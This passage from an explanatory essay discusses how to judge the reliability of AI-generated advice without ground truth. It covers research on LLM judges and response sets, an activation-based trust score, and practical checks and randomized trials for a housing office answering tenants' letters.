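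In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight judges, a small Mistral model made the most human-like decisions about what to suppress on the toxicity task, but the usual method ranked it seventh. The method's top choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 30% less consistent with human decisions. These are bad cases, and the usual method sometimes picks the best judge. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, the same judge came first on both a standard agreement measure and accuracy in estimating proportions.

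The reversals arise because judges choose differently when more than one rating seems acceptable. The researchers asked each judge for both kinds of rating and calculated the probability that a judge that chose an unfavourable rating would also have accepted a favourable one. On a test of summary fluency, this probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

These experiments used existing data in which human raters had made only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values for the same probability in humans and worked out the response sets that would follow. They used one value for all the items in a task, although some items are surely more doubtful than others. The experiments therefore show how much worse the usual method could do if people resolve doubt in these ways, not how much worse it does in practice.

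An office with limited time can add a clearly defined "depends" option to its questions. If it already has forced-choice ratings, it can ask clerks to rate a few items both ways and use those to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as full information. If it can't collect anything new, it should compare the full spread of human ratings with the judge's, rather than only the most common answers. One measure of that kind did nearly as well as response sets until the probability of a hidden second rating reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

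Response sets require more thought from the rater. If clerks can defend both "harsh" and "fine", the office still has to decide whether to send out such advice. Guerdan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because whoever uses the ratings can decide how to treat doubtful cases, and different uses may call for different decisions.

### Can anyone measure trust without ground truth?

A more ambitious approach does without human verdicts when a model is in use. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) propose scoring an answer by how typical it is of what a larger "expert" model would write. Despite the title, the score measures how trustworthy an answer is, not how much anyone trusts it. The method has four steps.

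1. Collect answers to the same questions from the expert model and from the smaller "student" model that people will use. Mark each of the student's tokens as correct if the expert has the same token in the same position, and as wrong otherwise.
2. For every token that occurs at least 1,000 times, learn which patterns in the student's internal activity go with a match.
3. When the student writes a new answer, use those patterns to estimate how likely each of its tokens is to match the expert's. The expert no longer has to be present.
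4. Combine these estimates with ordinary measures of the student's confidence into 15 numbers for the whole answer. Train a classifier on answers already labelled correct or incorrect, so that it can turn the 15 numbers into a probability that a new answer is correct.

The method's last step requires some ground truth, which limits the claim that the method works without it. The method can score a new answer without an answer key, but someone must have marked earlier answers right or wrong. Other programs that predict a model's mistakes from past results also need answers marked in this way.

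Ermilova and colleagues tested it on programs in BF, a minimal programming language, on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice medical questions. Their new scores added useful information to the standard confidence measures, most clearly for the programs and the medical questions. Results in mathematics were mixed. A classifier trained in one field sometimes worked in another, but not reliably in both directions.

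The answers to each of these tasks can be checked, because a program runs or fails and a multiple-choice question has a key. The tests are therefore relevant to questions that have a correct answer but take a lot of work to check, where an automatic warning could help a clerk decide when to send a surveyor. They provide no evidence about advice when several answers are good or the standard is disputed.

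Such advice may also be hard to score this way. If the expert model writes "please contact us by Friday" and the student writes "by Friday please contact us", no word is in the same position, so step 1 marks every word wrong. The later steps may reduce this problem, since they learn from many examples and use other signals. But when two replies are equally good, matching one of them is a poor measure of quality. And when clerks disagree about whether to press for arrears, replies would score higher if they took the view the expert model tends to express.

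For now, the method is more useful to developers than to the clerk, because it requires access to the student model's internal activity, which people who use a model through a website do not have.

### What a user can still establish

The office can't calculate one success rate for advice on difficult letters, but it can learn enough to make some decisions.

#### The parts that have answers

Most advice contains facts that are easy to check. The model's suggestion about the letter about damp might include how much rent the tenant owes, when she first complained, what the office's repairs policy requires and how long the office has to respond. A clerk can compare each of these with the records.

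If any factual mistake makes advice unfit to use, the success rate can't be higher than the share of advice without factual mistakes, whatever other standards the advice must meet. Suppose the clerk checks 60 pieces and finds no mistakes in 54 of them. The estimated upper limit on the success rate is then 90%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 95%, and the actual rate may be far lower. If she found only 30 without mistakes, the estimated limit would be 50%, and the office could reject unchecked use without settling the argument about arrears.

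The office can also divide the work the same way. The model could assemble the repair history and the amount owed, both of which a clerk can verify in a minute, and leave the decision about arrears to her. She would then rely heavily on the model for the facts in the reply and not at all for the decision.

#### The range of expert opinion

For the rest of the advice, the office can ask several experienced clerks to say independently whether they would be willing to use each piece. It should calculate the advice's success rate by each clerk's standard before averaging anything.

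Whether the office can rely on the model depends on where the range lies relative to the threshold. If the strictest clerk would accept 80% of the advice and the most lenient 92%, the model passes the 75% threshold by every clerk's standard, and the office can use it without resolving their disagreement. If the range runs from 40% to 60%, the model fails by every standard. In the earlier example, the range from 62% to 82% includes the threshold, so the decision depends on which standard the office adopts. A manager has to choose that standard, because further testing of the model can't determine which one to adopt.

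People may also disagree about the threshold. The office loses an hour when the advice is bad, but the tenant may lose far more if the reply wrongly blames her for the damp. If the office counts her loss, it will need a higher success rate.

The same ratings can show where reliance is safe. If all the clerks accept nearly every piece of advice about missed appointments but disagree about letters on arrears, the model can advise on missed appointments while a person deals with arrears. For letters that cause some disagreement, the clerk could see the range of her colleagues' opinions beside the advice, so she knows they might choose differently.

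#### Results of use

The office could also choose at random which letters clerks answer with the model's help, as in the trial suggested for routing, and compare what happens after the replies go out. This comparison doesn't require anyone to define the ideal reply in advance.

Such a trial needs a fair number of letters. Suppose clerks answer 200 letters with the advice and 200 without it, and 24% of tenants in the first group complain again within a month, compared with 33% in the second. The margin of error on that difference is about nine percentage points, as large as the difference itself, so the advice probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

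Outcomes can mislead too, since tenants may stop complaining either because the office has solved the problem or because they have given up. Choosing which outcomes to count also revives the dispute about standards. A clerk who wants to press for arrears will look at rent collected, while her colleague will look at whether the damp is gone and the family still has its home. The office can record all of these. If the advice improves every one, the clerks don't need to agree on which matters most. If rent collected rises while more repairs go undone, the clerks will have learned from the trial what they would give up under each standard.
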